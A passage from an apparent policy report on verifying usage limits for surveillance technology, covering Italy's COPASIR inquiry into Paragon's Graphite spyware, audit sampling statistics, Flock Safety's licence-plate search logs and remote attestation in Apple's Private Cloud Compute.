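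Three months later, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) published its first public report on its assessments, *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014). GNI conceded that claims of lawyer-client privilege and other concerns had limited what assessors could see, but added that, to its knowledge, no organisation had ever reviewed cases of this kind before. It also argues that the reviews depend on confidentiality, because companies would not discuss sensitive demands with civil society groups if the details were going to be published.

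Civil society members of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) can question a company about real cases, which very few outsiders can do. But a gag order that stops a company from telling the public about a demand will usually stop it from telling an assessor too. In the 2015/16 round, GNI found that all five companies it assessed were compliant, including Yahoo, which had installed a secret email scanner in 2015. The published verdict doesn't show whether the assessor knew about the scanner.

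### Paragon's ban on targeting journalists

COPASIR could question the government customer as well as the company. Its inquiry concerned Graphite, spyware made by the Israeli company Paragon Solutions. An attacker added the victim to a WhatsApp group and sent a PDF. Graphite installed itself when the phone automatically previewed the file, so the victim didn't have to open it.

WhatsApp fixed the vulnerability in December 2024 and on 31 January 2025 warned roughly 90 people that they had probably been targeted. Seven of their phone numbers were Italian, including that of Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage. WhatsApp also warned Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia of Mediterranea Saving Humans, a charity that rescues migrants at sea.

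Paragon told the parliamentary committee COPASIR that it sold only to public bodies in countries that respect human rights. Its customers included both of Italy's intelligence agencies, AISE (foreign) and AISI (domestic). COPASIR's *Relazione sull'utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite» da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025) reports that their contracts prohibited using Graphite against journalists and human rights activists. Like Anthropic with Claude Gov, Paragon said it could not see what its customers did, including whom they targeted, so it could not check compliance by itself.

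### What the committee inspected

COPASIR has ten members from both houses of parliament, and by law its chair comes from the opposition. It lacks the powers of a full parliamentary inquiry, but it can enter the intelligence agencies' offices after notifying the prime minister. It held eight hearings. Witnesses included Paragon, WhatsApp's owner Meta, the heads of both agencies, and Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates spyware. Members also read the surveillance authorisations in the archives of the prosecutor general in Rome and of the department that coordinates the agencies.

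On 7 May 2025 they visited both agencies and searched Graphite's records themselves. Operators must log in with a username and password. The system stores material taken from targets' phones in a database, and it records every operation and login, including maintenance visits by Paragon, in an audit register. The customer can delete entries from the database but cannot delete the audit register. Both are on the customer's own servers.

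The members searched for the phone number on which Cancellato had received WhatsApp's warning and found no operation against it at either agency. They also found no request to put him under surveillance by any other means, and concluded that the Italian agencies had not used Graphite on him. They noted that a foreign customer could in principle have done so, because Paragon's contracts did not exclude Italian numbers.

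The agencies had used Graphite on Casarini and Caccia, and COPASIR found that the government had properly authorised it. The committee also reported that this use had not broken the contract's ban on targeting activists, because the agencies had investigated the two men over possible involvement in irregular immigration and not "as human rights activists". Their activism was rescuing migrants at sea, so on this reading the ban protected them very little. COPASIR attributed this reading to its witnesses and did not challenge it. An AI provider's ban on "domestic surveillance" could be narrowed in the same way if the agency's own explanation of its purpose determines whether the ban applies.

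The report puts the end of the operation against Casarini in May 2024, but it dates the authorisation to use Graphite in that operation to 5 September 2024. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as a typing error or a later phase of the operation, but COPASIR did not give one.

In *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025), Osservatorio Nessuno asked whether COPASIR's members had simply trusted the software's graphical interface. The concern is sensible because a search screen shows only what the software retrieves, while a specialist with a full copy of the underlying records could look for missing entries or changed timestamps. COPASIR did not describe any such test. Its account of deletion is also unclear, because a later passage refers to databases that public bodies can erase only with the supplier's help.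 If that describes Graphite's audit register, the agency and Paragon could delete records by working together, though neither could do so alone.

### What the phones showed

Citizen Lab looked for evidence on the victims' phones, which neither Paragon nor the agencies controlled. By March 2025 it had confirmed infections on Casarini's and Caccia's phones from Graphite traces in the devices' logs. In June, a week after COPASIR approved its report, Citizen Lab confirmed "with high confidence" that someone had also targeted a second Fanpage journalist, Ciro Pellegrino, and an unnamed prominent European journalist, according to The Record. The same Paragon customer had apparently targeted both, according to the Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists' phones were infiltrated with spyware*. Citizen Lab could not yet confirm that Graphite had reached Cancellato's phone.

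Prosecutors in Rome and Naples commissioned their own tests. According to Cronache della Campania's *Paragon case* (2026), police specialists and university professors examined the phones of seven people, and magistrates heard the heads of both agencies as witnesses. In March 2026 the prosecutors announced that Cancellato's phone did have traces of spyware, as did Casarini's and Caccia's. All three infections dated from the early hours of 14 December 2024, and the experts thought the attacks might be part of a single campaign.

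The prosecutors had also inspected AISI's Graphite server. They found operations against Casarini and Caccia but, like COPASIR, none against Cancellato. A different Paragon customer might have attacked Cancellato on the same night by coincidence, the operation might have gone through a system that the prosecutors did not describe, or the AISI record might be incomplete. The evidence made public so far does not show which explanation is right, and the Italian government denies hacking him.

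Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026) quotes the lab's researcher John Scott-Railton asking why earlier official investigations had not confirmed the hack. COPASIR had leaned against concluding that Cancellato was hacked, stressing that Citizen Lab had found no trace of Graphite on his phone and that Meta could not be certain whom the spyware had affected. COPASIR was right that the evidence was incomplete at the time, but a clean log and an inconclusive phone test did not rule out an attack.

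Phone tests also have limits. Citizen Lab had found traces of spyware on Pellegrino's phone, but the prosecutors' experts found none there or on the other three phones. A phone may overwrite its logs within months, and spyware is designed to leave as few traces as possible. A positive result is therefore much stronger evidence than a negative one.

The inquiry worked as well as it did because COPASIR had a legal right to enter the agencies and because the system recorded each operation under an operator's name. WhatsApp's warning also gave the members a specific phone number to search for, so they didn't have to guess which journalists to look up. The logs could support a finding about Cancellato only if they were complete, and nobody could check that from the logs alone. Only evidence from the phones, which the agencies did not control, showed that an attack remained unexplained.

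COPASIR nevertheless asked parliament to consider rules under which an official body would check whether surveillance was lawful before a company such as WhatsApp warned its users. The committee was rightly concerned that these warnings can expose a legitimate investigation of a terrorist or a spy. But if such a rule had let officials hold back the warnings in January 2025, COPASIR might have had nothing to investigate.

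### Why the contract ended

Paragon and the Italian government disagree about how their contract ended. Newspapers reported on 6 February 2025 that Paragon had terminated it. Six days later, the government told parliament that nobody had terminated it. According to COPASIR, Paragon and both agencies agreed on 14 February to stop using Graphite on new targets while the committee investigated, and they later decided to end the contract.

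After COPASIR published its report, Paragon gave a different account, saying it had cancelled the contract because the Italian authorities declined a technical check that could have established whether anyone had used Graphite against Cancellato (Amnesty International's *Italy* (2025)). The Record noted that COPASIR's report had left out Paragon's offer of a check. The committee responded by declassifying the transcript of its hearing with the company, according to Decode39's *Paragon dispute spurs Italy's intel committee to declassify spyware hearing*.

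The intelligence services confirmed that they had refused the proposed inspection of their logs, calling it "invasive, unverifiable in terms of scope, results and methodology", and incompatible with national security. Il Sole 24 Ore reported the same reasons. Few intelligence agencies would let a foreign company's engineers search a list of their targets, so the refusal isn't evidence of guilt. Paragon had a commercial interest in appearing strict, since it sold itself as a responsible spyware maker.

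Paragon's experience suggests that a provider that wants to enforce a usage limit on a secret customer should negotiate a right to audit before the sale. Paragon's contract contained a clear ban, and a log could have shown whether the ban was broken, but when Paragon asked to see the log, its only leverage was to end the contract. It might have done better with an audit clause that set out an agreed list of records, a cleared inspector acceptable to both sides, and a narrow output such as "yes" or "no" for a given phone number. Those terms would have answered much of the agencies' objection about scope and method.

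The case remains unresolved. In June, Violante's *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (2026) reported that Paragon had not answered the Italian judiciary's requests for assistance, which were sent to Israel. In August, COPASIR approved its *Relazione sull'attività svolta dal 1° gennaio al 31 dicembre 2025* (2026), which mentions further cases involving other journalists and well-known business figures. The committee asked the government for information about these cases and was assured that the agencies had acted lawfully. The report does not describe any new search of the logs, so outsiders have little more than the government's assurance about those cases.

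*Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reported in November that the activists still dispute that the surveillance of them was justified. Of the five European countries it covered, only Greece had convicted anyone, and the four people convicted were linked to the spyware company, not the government. In 2023, the European Parliament recommended that independent bodies get access to the data needed to investigate abuses and that the EU set up a laboratory to examine victims' phones. Neither recommendation has been put into practice.

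### How many requests to check

COPASIR knew which phone numbers to look for, but an auditor checking a language model usually has no such list and would have to sample requests at random.

Suppose one request in 10,000 breaks a usage limit. A randomly chosen request then has a 0.9999 chance of complying, so the chance that 10,000 of them all comply is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37 percent. An auditor who checks 10,000 requests therefore has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one violation. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 30,000 requests.

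| Requests checked | If 1 in 100 breaks the limit | If 1 in 1,000 does | If 1 in 10,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

The top row uses eight cases, the number in a typical GNI assessment. GNI doesn't choose its cases at random, so the percentages don't apply directly to its assessments, but they show why eight cases are too few to establish that violations are rare.

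Checking 30,000 requests is feasible. At a minute each, it would take 500 hours, or about three months for one full-time reviewer. If the agency had sent 10 million requests and the auditor found no violations in the sample, the auditor could be fairly confident that fewer than about 1,000 requests broke the limit, but the sample could easily have missed a few hundred violations.

These figures are correct only if the log is complete and the auditor recognises every violation in the sample. If an agency routes forbidden work through a system that keeps no log, or deletes the entries, no sample of any size will contain that work. An auditor who recognises only half of the violations has a 39 percent chance of finding at least one in a sample of 10,000 requests, and needs to sample about 60,000 for a 95 percent chance.

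Recognising a violation is probably the harder problem with language models, because a surveillance programme can consist of requests that each look harmless. The auditor can partly address this by sampling users or projects instead of single requests and reading everything each one did in a week. Checking more of the accounts with unusually heavy use also makes sense, but the auditor still needs a random sample because a careful violator would try to look ordinary.

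### Cleared auditors for military AI

The United States already has public auditors who can read classified records. They don't need a provider's permission to investigate the Pentagon, and unlike GNI's assessors, they are not paid by the company.

The Pentagon's inspector general is closest to the records and could, in principle, examine the logs and risk scores from a system such as Claude Gov. But the Secretary of Defense can block an audit that involves operational plans or intelligence, on the ground that national security requires it, and must then explain the decision to Congress. The president can also dismiss the inspector general, which further weakens this check.

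The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is outside the executive branch. It has a broad legal right to agency records and can sue for them, except for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. Under 10 U.S.C. § 4022, a prototype agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments must normally let the GAO examine the company's records too. OpenAI's Pentagon deal, which has a ceiling of $200 million, is apparently such an agreement. The law allows exemptions, and outsiders can't tell whether one applies, but the GAO may already have a right to see records that were blacked out in the public release.

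Congressional committees have more political power but few technical staff, so they would probably rely on the GAO or an inspector general to review thousands of prompts.

The auditors currently seem to have little capacity compared with the amount of AI the military is buying. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) found that basic facts about which systems the Pentagon is adopting, and whether their use follows the rules, are often hidden from Congress. The military's inventories of its AI projects are secret. Many systems are also proprietary, so the Pentagon itself may lack the data to monitor them. Toh and Ayoub add that the Pentagon has sharply reduced its testing of major weapons systems. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing to 46 people, about half its previous staff.

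An American auditor would also lack the kind of evidence that helped in Italy, where Graphite left traces on its victims' phones. When an analyst feeds someone's location history into a language model, that person receives no message and has no device to examine. The best substitute may be the provider's consumption records. If the provider billed for 10 million requests and the agency's log contains 9 million, the auditor knows, without reading any prompts, that the log is incomplete. On an air-gapped network, the provider may have no independent count, so the auditor would need a log that reveals tampering.

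### What Congress has required

Existing law relies more on reports about military AI than on independent audits. The defence act for fiscal 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The act for fiscal 2026 requires it to set up a team to develop a common method of assessing AI models. Both could produce useful information, but the Pentagon writes the reports and runs the team. Neither measure requires anyone outside the department to sample how analysts use a commercial model.

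In April 2026 Axios wrote that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI, though advocacy groups hoped to add some to the next annual defence bill. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute wanted more transparency about AI companies' dealings with the Pentagon and better testing before deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, wanted Congress to verify AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract. Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

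Testing before deployment would help with configuration, but it can't show what an analyst does with the model six months later. The second group also proposed a "five-second rule" to give a human operator at least a few seconds to consider an AI weapon's recommendation before approving it. An auditor could check compliance using a log with reliable timestamps, so the rule is easier to enforce than a requirement for "appropriate" human judgement. But the log would show only that the operator waited, and a tired officer could still approve every recommendation after five seconds.

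A law meant to verify usage limits would have to require the Pentagon to keep complete logs and give the GAO or the inspector general access to those logs and to the provider's consumption totals. Congress could also adopt GNI's rule that assessors must state whether they had enough access. Without describing any missions, the auditor could publish the number of requests it sampled, the share of deployments it could reach, and whether anyone had refused it records. If it reported that it had checked 30,000 random requests but could reach only half of the deployments, outsiders would know that the result did not cover the other half.

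## Flock Safety's search logs

COPASIR's members had to visit two intelligence agencies to read Graphite's logs, but an outsider could see how US police use Flock Safety's number-plate cameras by sending a public-records request to a small-town police department. Flock's logs showed searches for immigrants, protesters and a woman who had had an abortion. Flock then removed many of the details that had helped outsiders find such searches.

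### A shared network of cameras

Flock's roadside cameras photograph every passing car. Its software stores the car's plate, make and colour, along with the time and place, in a database that police can search without a warrant. Networked cameras like these can reconstruct a vehicle's movements over days or weeks (Seets, *What We Know*, Pew Research Center, 2026). Flock had more than 120,000 cameras by August 2026, according to Axios (*Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026).

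Flock says its customers own the data, and each police department decides which others may search its cameras. Many departments share with others nationwide, so an officer can search cameras in thousands of towns at once. Police credit the system with finding missing people and violent suspects, and Flock estimates that it helped with more than a million investigations in 2025.

State laws, police departments and Flock itself limit these searches. A 2023 Illinois law prohibits sharing plate data with police investigating out-of-state abortions or undocumented immigrants, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). California restricts sharing with other states. Some police departments ban the use of plate readers to monitor protests and other activities that the First Amendment protects. Flock requires a reason for every search and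 has blocked some reasons since June 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI set their own limits, whereas most of the limits on Flock searches come from legislatures and customers, and Flock runs the software that has to apply them.

### What an entry recorded

The website Have I Been Flocked? collects Flock audit logs. Its guide, *How to Request Audit Logs*, describes two main logs that a police department can download. The organisation audit lists searches by the department's own officers, and the network audit lists other agencies' searches of the department's cameras. Each entry gives the searching agency, the time, the number of cameras, the stated reason and any case number. Until late 2025, entries in the network audit could also include the officer's name and the licence plate.

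A nationwide search is hard to keep secret because it leaves an entry in the network audit of every agency whose cameras it covers. Thousands of agencies may hold a copy. If a Texas sheriff refuses to release the department's searches, a requester can ask a police department in Minnesota or Illinois for its network audit instead.

### Immigration searches

Anonymous researchers obtained the network audit of the police department in Danville, Illinois, and gave it to 404 Media. The outlet's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported in May 2025 that the audit contained more than 4,000 searches connected, or possibly connected, to immigration. The entries ran from June 2024 to early May 2025, according to Reason's *Illinois Cops Gave ICE Access to More Than 5,000 Surveillance Cameras Nationwide*. Officers around the country had given reasons such as "immigration"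 and "ICE+ERO", which refers to the deportation branch of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

ICE had no contract with Flock. Reporters asked police departments and sheriffs about the log entries, and some said they had searched at the federal government's request or as an informal favour. These answers support the finding much more strongly than a keyword count alone would. But the total includes searches that may not have concerned immigration, so it is not a count of favours for ICE.

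The police were often open about their searches. When logs from Texas school districts showed similar searches, several police leaders acknowledged helping the Department of Homeland Security, according to Piedmont Exedra's *ICE taps into school security cameras to aid Trump's immigration crackdown* (2026). A Texas officer could follow every local rule and still use Illinois cameras for a purpose Illinois prohibits.

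### The abortion search and the Illinois audit

Earlier in 2025, police in Texas had run a search and given a reason that included the words "abortion, search for female". Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias said the police had illegally used Illinois data to look for a woman over a matter related to abortion care. Flock disputed that anyone had used its system to prosecute a woman seeking health care, according to ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*. The log alone doesn't show whether the police wanted to get the woman to hospital or charge her, because an officer might type the same words in either case. Records describe the case as a "death investigation", which suggests that the police were not only concerned for her welfare.

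In June Giannoulias told Flock to shut off out-of-state access and announced an audit of data sharing by a sample of 12 local police agencies, Capitol News Illinois and WAND reported. In August his office said Flock had broken state law by letting US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) search Illinois cameras. Giannoulias said Flock's leaders had not known about the company's pilot programme with CBP. An Associated Press report, quoted in Capitol Fax's *Giannoulias audit shows Illinois license plate data shared with US Customs* (2025), noted that he did not say CBP had been looking for immigrants. The audit therefore established who had access but not the purpose of their searches.

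Flock paused its pilots with CBP and with Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE. In *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025), Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, promised customers more training and said the company would correct the public record where it had "inadvertently provided incomplete information".

According to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*, logs from three police departments showed that CBP regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras during its pilot. One of the departments said it had not known it was sharing with CBP. Senator Ron Wyden later said that other federal bodies also had access, including the Secret Service and the Navy's criminal investigators, according to 404 Media's *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network*.

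### Twelve million searches

EFF published the largest analysis in November 2025. It used public-records requests to collect logs of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025, and looked for protest-related terms in the reason field. More than 50 agencies had run hundreds of such searches. Police in Tempe, Arizona, linked three searches to a "No Kings" protest against the Trump administration, and were apparently looking for any red vehicle that had passed during a certain period.

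Not all of these searches targeted protesters. Police in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 searches after a tip that someone planned to cause harm during protests. EFF also acknowledged that some of the others may have concerned real crimes, although most log entries listed no crime.

EFF's method could also miss protest searches, because it found only those whose stated reasons included protests or related terms. About 20 percent of the entries, or some 2.4 million searches, had vague reasons such as "investigation" or "query". If one in a thousand of those concerned a protest, they would add 2,400 to the hundreds that EFF identified.

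Flock Safety's *Does Flock Enable Mass Surveillance?* argues that reported misuse is a small fraction of millions of searches and does not show systematic monitoring. The claim about the fraction is correct for the searches EFF could identify. But the logs don't show how common misuse is overall, because officers who misuse the system have good reason to give a vague reason for a search.

EFF later found many uses that Flock and the police seldom mention when promoting the cameras. In Buford, Georgia, school police ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils lived in the district. These made up over half of all their searches. The school system defended them as a way to prevent residency fraud. Police in Delhi Township, Ohio, ran 35 searches related to students. They told EFF they had been investigating forms they already suspected were false, and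 promised to document such searches better.

When EFF asked police about searches, their explanations sometimes differed from the logged reasons. The logged reason for one search in Davidson, North Carolina, was "Employment Background", which outsiders would have misread without the police chief's explanation. The chief called the entry a "poor choice of words" and said the search concerned a possible breach of a protective order, which a background check had revealed.

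### Reasons that explain nothing

Officers type the reason for each search themselves, and for years the software accepted almost anything. *The High Crime of “LMAO”* (Alajaji and Maass, 2026) reports that in May 2025 an officer in Goshen searched 82,413 cameras and gave the reason as "idk". An officer in Oklahoma searched over 83,000 after typing "ghjhghjg". EFF contacted the departments involved and found that few, if any, had meaningfully disciplined anyone, according to *Cops Are Giving Complete Nonsense Reasons to Search Thousands of Flock Cameras* (Landymore, 2026).

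In June 2025 Flock introduced a filter on the reason field to block impermissible searches, such as abortion-related searches of cameras in Illinois. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), quoted in Slashdot's *Flock's 'Creepy Cameras' Remain Major Threat to Privacy Despite Small Recent Changes*, said officers soon learned that they could type "investigation" or "hehehe" instead. A filter like this mostly stops people who describe a forbidden search honestly, and it may teach them to hide the purpose of their searches.

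Flock also announced that it did not log searches its software had flagged as problematic, according to Have I Been Flocked?'s *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. An officer could therefore enter a forbidden reason, see it fail and enter another, leaving only the acceptable reason on record. A log of blocked attempts would help an auditor detect this. If an officer entered a reason related to abortion and a minute later searched the same plate for an "investigation", that would be fairly good evidence of evasion.

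In late 2025 Flock began replacing the free-text field with a menu. TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches with answers like "LMAO"* (2026) reports that many officers now select "other". But the menu produced some clearer entries. 404 Media's *Florida’s Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reported that Florida's wildlife police selected categories such as "Immigration (civil/administrative) - I.C.E." for searches that each covered more than 5,000 networks. A menu makes honest entries easier to count, but an officer can still select a false reason.

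The log can also be wrong about who searched. Federal immigration officers have used logins borrowed from local police, so an entry may name an agency that only lent its account. Search logs also leave out hotlists, which are lists of plates to look for. Cameras compare each passing plate with a hotlist instantly, without an officer running a search (Maass, 2026, *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*). Flock records changes to hotlists in a separate event log, which only some agencies can export, so an outsider who requests only the search log won't see them.

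### Thinner logs

Some police departments released network audits without redacting the license plates. The website Have I Been Flocked? put these audits in a searchable tool that soon covered more than 2.3 million plates, including those of people in active investigations across the country. Flock contacted its web hosts, alleging that the site violated Flock's intellectual property and endangered police officers, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*.

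Flock had already begun to reduce what outsiders could see. In September 2025 it advised customers to consider redacting plates, reasons and case numbers before releasing logs. In October it let them remove reasons and case numbers from the logs on their public web pages. It made larger changes to the network audit that winter, starting on 11 December. An email quoted in Have I Been Flocked?'s *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* said the changes would "protect active investigations and ensure officer safety".

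| Detail in the network audit | How outsiders could use it | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Agency, time and number of cameras | To see who searched and how widely | Still available |
| Reason in the officer's own words | To find searches about protests, immigration or abortion | Removed, though menu categories can still appear |
| Officer's name | To notice one person's unusual searches | Removed |
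| Plate and description of the vehicle | To notice repeated searches for one car | Removed |

Flock had a legitimate reason to hide plates. A suspect could look up a plate and learn of an investigation, and a violent partner could learn that police were looking for someone who had fled. With network audits, a mistake by one department can expose the investigations of thousands of others.

But hiding plates and names also makes some abuses harder to find. In Joplin, Missouri, an officer left the police after an investigation into suspected stalking with Flock. *Sunlight for the Surveillers*, by the site's creator, van Pelt, says that citizens noticed the pattern in published logs after the department's own oversight had missed it for 14 months. Van Pelt is defending the site and so is not neutral, but the citizens could hardly have spotted repeated searches for one car in a log without plates.

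Flock could protect most of this information and keep the logs useful by replacing each officer's name and each plate with a random code that stays the same across entries. Outsiders could then see, for example, that officer 4417 had searched for the same car 60 times, without learning who the officer or the car's owner was. If they found something suspicious, an inspector with the key to the codes could identify both. Someone who already knew when police had searched for a particular car might still work out its code, so publishing entries a few months late would be safer.

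Publicity also affects what officers write. AI-Radar's *Flock* reports that after the redaction error, an intelligence centre in the Houston area advised police to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons for searching. If other departments follow this advice, future logs will contain fewer alarming words even if officers run the same searches.

### Checking the reason against something else

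*Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) describes the stricter rules Flock announced in August 2026. By 1 January, officers must enter a code from their department's records system that ties each search to a case, and the software will automatically flag emergency exceptions for review. Every police customer must use a tool that looks for abnormal searches and locks out the user until the department investigates. Departments can choose which types of offence outside agencies may search their cameras for, and Flock is cutting the standard storage period from 30 days to seven.

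The case code is probably the best of these changes for verification, because a reviewer can compare the search with a separate record. An officer who searches for a former partner's car now has to link the search to a real case, and the case file may show that the car is unrelated. The code won't stop a department that wants to help ICE, since the department can open a case for that purpose.

The audit tool has caught some abuses. That week police in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees, some for allegedly searching for friends and family. The department said a voluntary version of the tool had alerted it. But ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock’s Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* points out that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tool might catch 95 percent of them or 5 percent. It calls for an independent evaluation.

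The political response has been stronger than the technical one. More than 50 agencies or local governments cancelled, suspended or rejected contracts or switched off cameras between January and mid-August 2026, according to a tracker run by the campaign group DeFlock. *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in November that ICE was still getting data by asking local police. Flock replied that it is the only major provider of plate readers without a contract with the Department of Homeland Security, but immigration officers can receive the data without one.

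### Logs of AI use

Civilian agencies could publish similar logs of how they use language models. An entry might give the office, the month, a purpose code such as "translation" or "benefit claims", the number of requests and the number of people whose records the model processed. An agency should also publish the share of requests under "other", since readers would learn little from the codes if that share were high. One instruction to an AI agent can set off thousands of requests, so agencies would do better to record a purpose for each project than for each request.

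The prompts would mostly have to stay private. A plate search identifies one car, but a prompt may contain a whole medical file, a witness statement or confidential legal advice. Redacting millions of prompts would be slow, and one mistake could expose far more than a plate number.

An auditor with permission to read prompts could check their purpose more easily than that of a plate search, because a prompt often describes the task, while a plate number doesn't show why an officer is looking for the car. The auditor, or a classifier, could compare the purpose code with the request and flag a project labelled "translation" whose users repeatedly ask for people's home addresses. The agency could publish the rate of such mismatches without releasing any prompts.

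Outsiders would also lose access to duplicate logs. If an agency refused to release its record of AI use, usually no police department in another state would have a copy, and public-records laws generally don't cover the provider's own files. A legislature could require agencies to send a copy to an independent auditor every month, which would also make it harder to delete entries later.

Public-records laws largely exempt classified use. It took a lawsuit to obtain even redacted copies of the Pentagon's AI contracts, and a log of what military analysts ask a model would be much more sensitive. Purpose codes could still help a cleared auditor decide which projects to examine. But analysts who know which codes attract attention can avoid them, so the auditor would also need random samples.

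## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and remote attestation

Flock could remove details from its logs because it runs the software that writes them. With remote attestation, an outsider can check which software a computer is running without taking the operator's word for it. Apple has used the technique since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too complex for a phone or laptop. Apple built the system to prove that nobody, including its own staff, can read or keep those requests. Attestation can also help outsiders verify that a provider enforces a usage limit, although they need proof of almost the opposite, that something examines every request.

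### How a phone checks a server

Attestation relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one, so a few dozen characters can identify all the software on a server.

The software normally runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest. Even an administrator who controls the operating system can't read the environment's memory or alter the program inside. On Apple's servers, the isolated area is in effect the whole machine, because Apple left out the remote login and debugging tools that administrators usually use.

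Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a check that takes place before a phone sends anything:

1. Apple enters the hash of each software release in a public log.
2. When a server starts, its hardware hashes the software as it loads.
3. The server's security chip vouches for the result with a secret key that can't leave the chip.
4. The phone checks the signature against a certificate issued for that particular server.
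5. The phone looks for the hash in the public log. If it is there, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The log is append-only, which means its operator can add entries but can't change or delete old ones without readers being able to tell. The log has a fingerprint of its own that depends on every entry, so rewriting an old entry would change a fingerprint that readers may have saved. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an operator can still show different versions of the log to different readers, or present an old version as the current one. Readers can catch this by comparing copies or relying on independent witnesses.

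Apple could write a special version of the software for one person's requests and sign it like any other, but it would have to list that version in the public log. Apple also sends requests through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address, so that an attacker can't easily steer a chosen person's requests to a compromised server.

### What researchers can inspect

Apple publishes the software for every release it deploys, so researchers can compute the hash themselves and look for it in the log. They can also run a slightly modified version on a Mac and read part of the source code for the components most important to security. AppleInsider reported that Apple pays up to $1 million to anyone who runs their own code on the system with whatever privileges they choose.

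Apple gives itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so phones could send requests to servers running it for weeks before anyone outside Apple has examined it. Most of the code is available only in compiled form, which is much harder to read than source code. If a release were bad, the log would preserve the evidence, but the release might already have handled millions of requests.

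Outsiders can't inspect the hardware in the same way. Apple says it takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, checks the server again at the data centre, and has an unaffiliated observer monitor the process. These are sensible precautions, but outsiders have to trust Apple's account of them. Apple also makes the phone that does the checking, the server being checked and the list of approved hashes. It could therefore cheat through the hardware or the certificates, but cheating through the software would leave a public trace.

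In June 2026 Apple began extending the system to Google's data centres, using Intel and NVIDIA processors and a Google security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, hardware from at least two independent vendors must attest to the software on any component that could leak user data if compromised, so a forger would need both vendors' keys. Apple also keeps an append-only list of every machine in the Google part of the system. Apple alone still approves the software. It said it would phase in the full protections over the summer.

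### Private AI at Google and OpenAI

Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, and hired the security firm NCC Group to review it. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, 20 of them on attestation and encryption between the system's parts (NCC Group, 2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported that the consultants found three problems in the attestation mechanism, and a timing weakness in the relay that could reveal who had sent a request under certain conditions. Google considered the timing weakness low risk because traffic from many users would hide any individual's requests. The review is encouraging, but it also shows that attestation code can contain mistakes that only specialists with Google's cooperation are likely to find.

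A common mistake is to leave something out of the hash. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) notes that an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system found this to be a major source of weaknesses. If a setting outside the hash can switch off a safeguard, the hash will still be correct when the safeguard is off.

In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to monitor business customers without reading their prompts. An automated system reviews a customer's requests. When it raises an alert, the customer receives it in full, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares more. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's practice of keeping business customers' data for 30 days if they use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

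The system looks at related requests together. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* explains that the steps of a cyberattack can each look like ordinary research. The steps of a surveillance programme can too, so this approach might suit a government customer. A provider could learn that an agency had set off a severe surveillance alert without seeing a classified prompt. The provider would then have to ask the agency what had happened, and the agency could decline to answer.

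OpenAI had not published the technical details at the time of the preview, but it promised a white paper for September. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, listed appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Ansari rated attested use of AI models "near-term", which in that survey means roughly two or three years from deployment. Ansari also found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had documented a confidential service of this kind.

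### Proving that a test or a safeguard ran

Researchers have also used attestation to prove claims about a model's safety. *Attestable Audits* proposes a system in which an auditor loads a test into a trusted execution environment and the provider loads a model, without either having to show theirs to the other. The hardware runs the test and signs the result, which goes into a public log. Each answer a user later receives carries a signature linking it to the tested model. The prototype could run only a small, compressed model.

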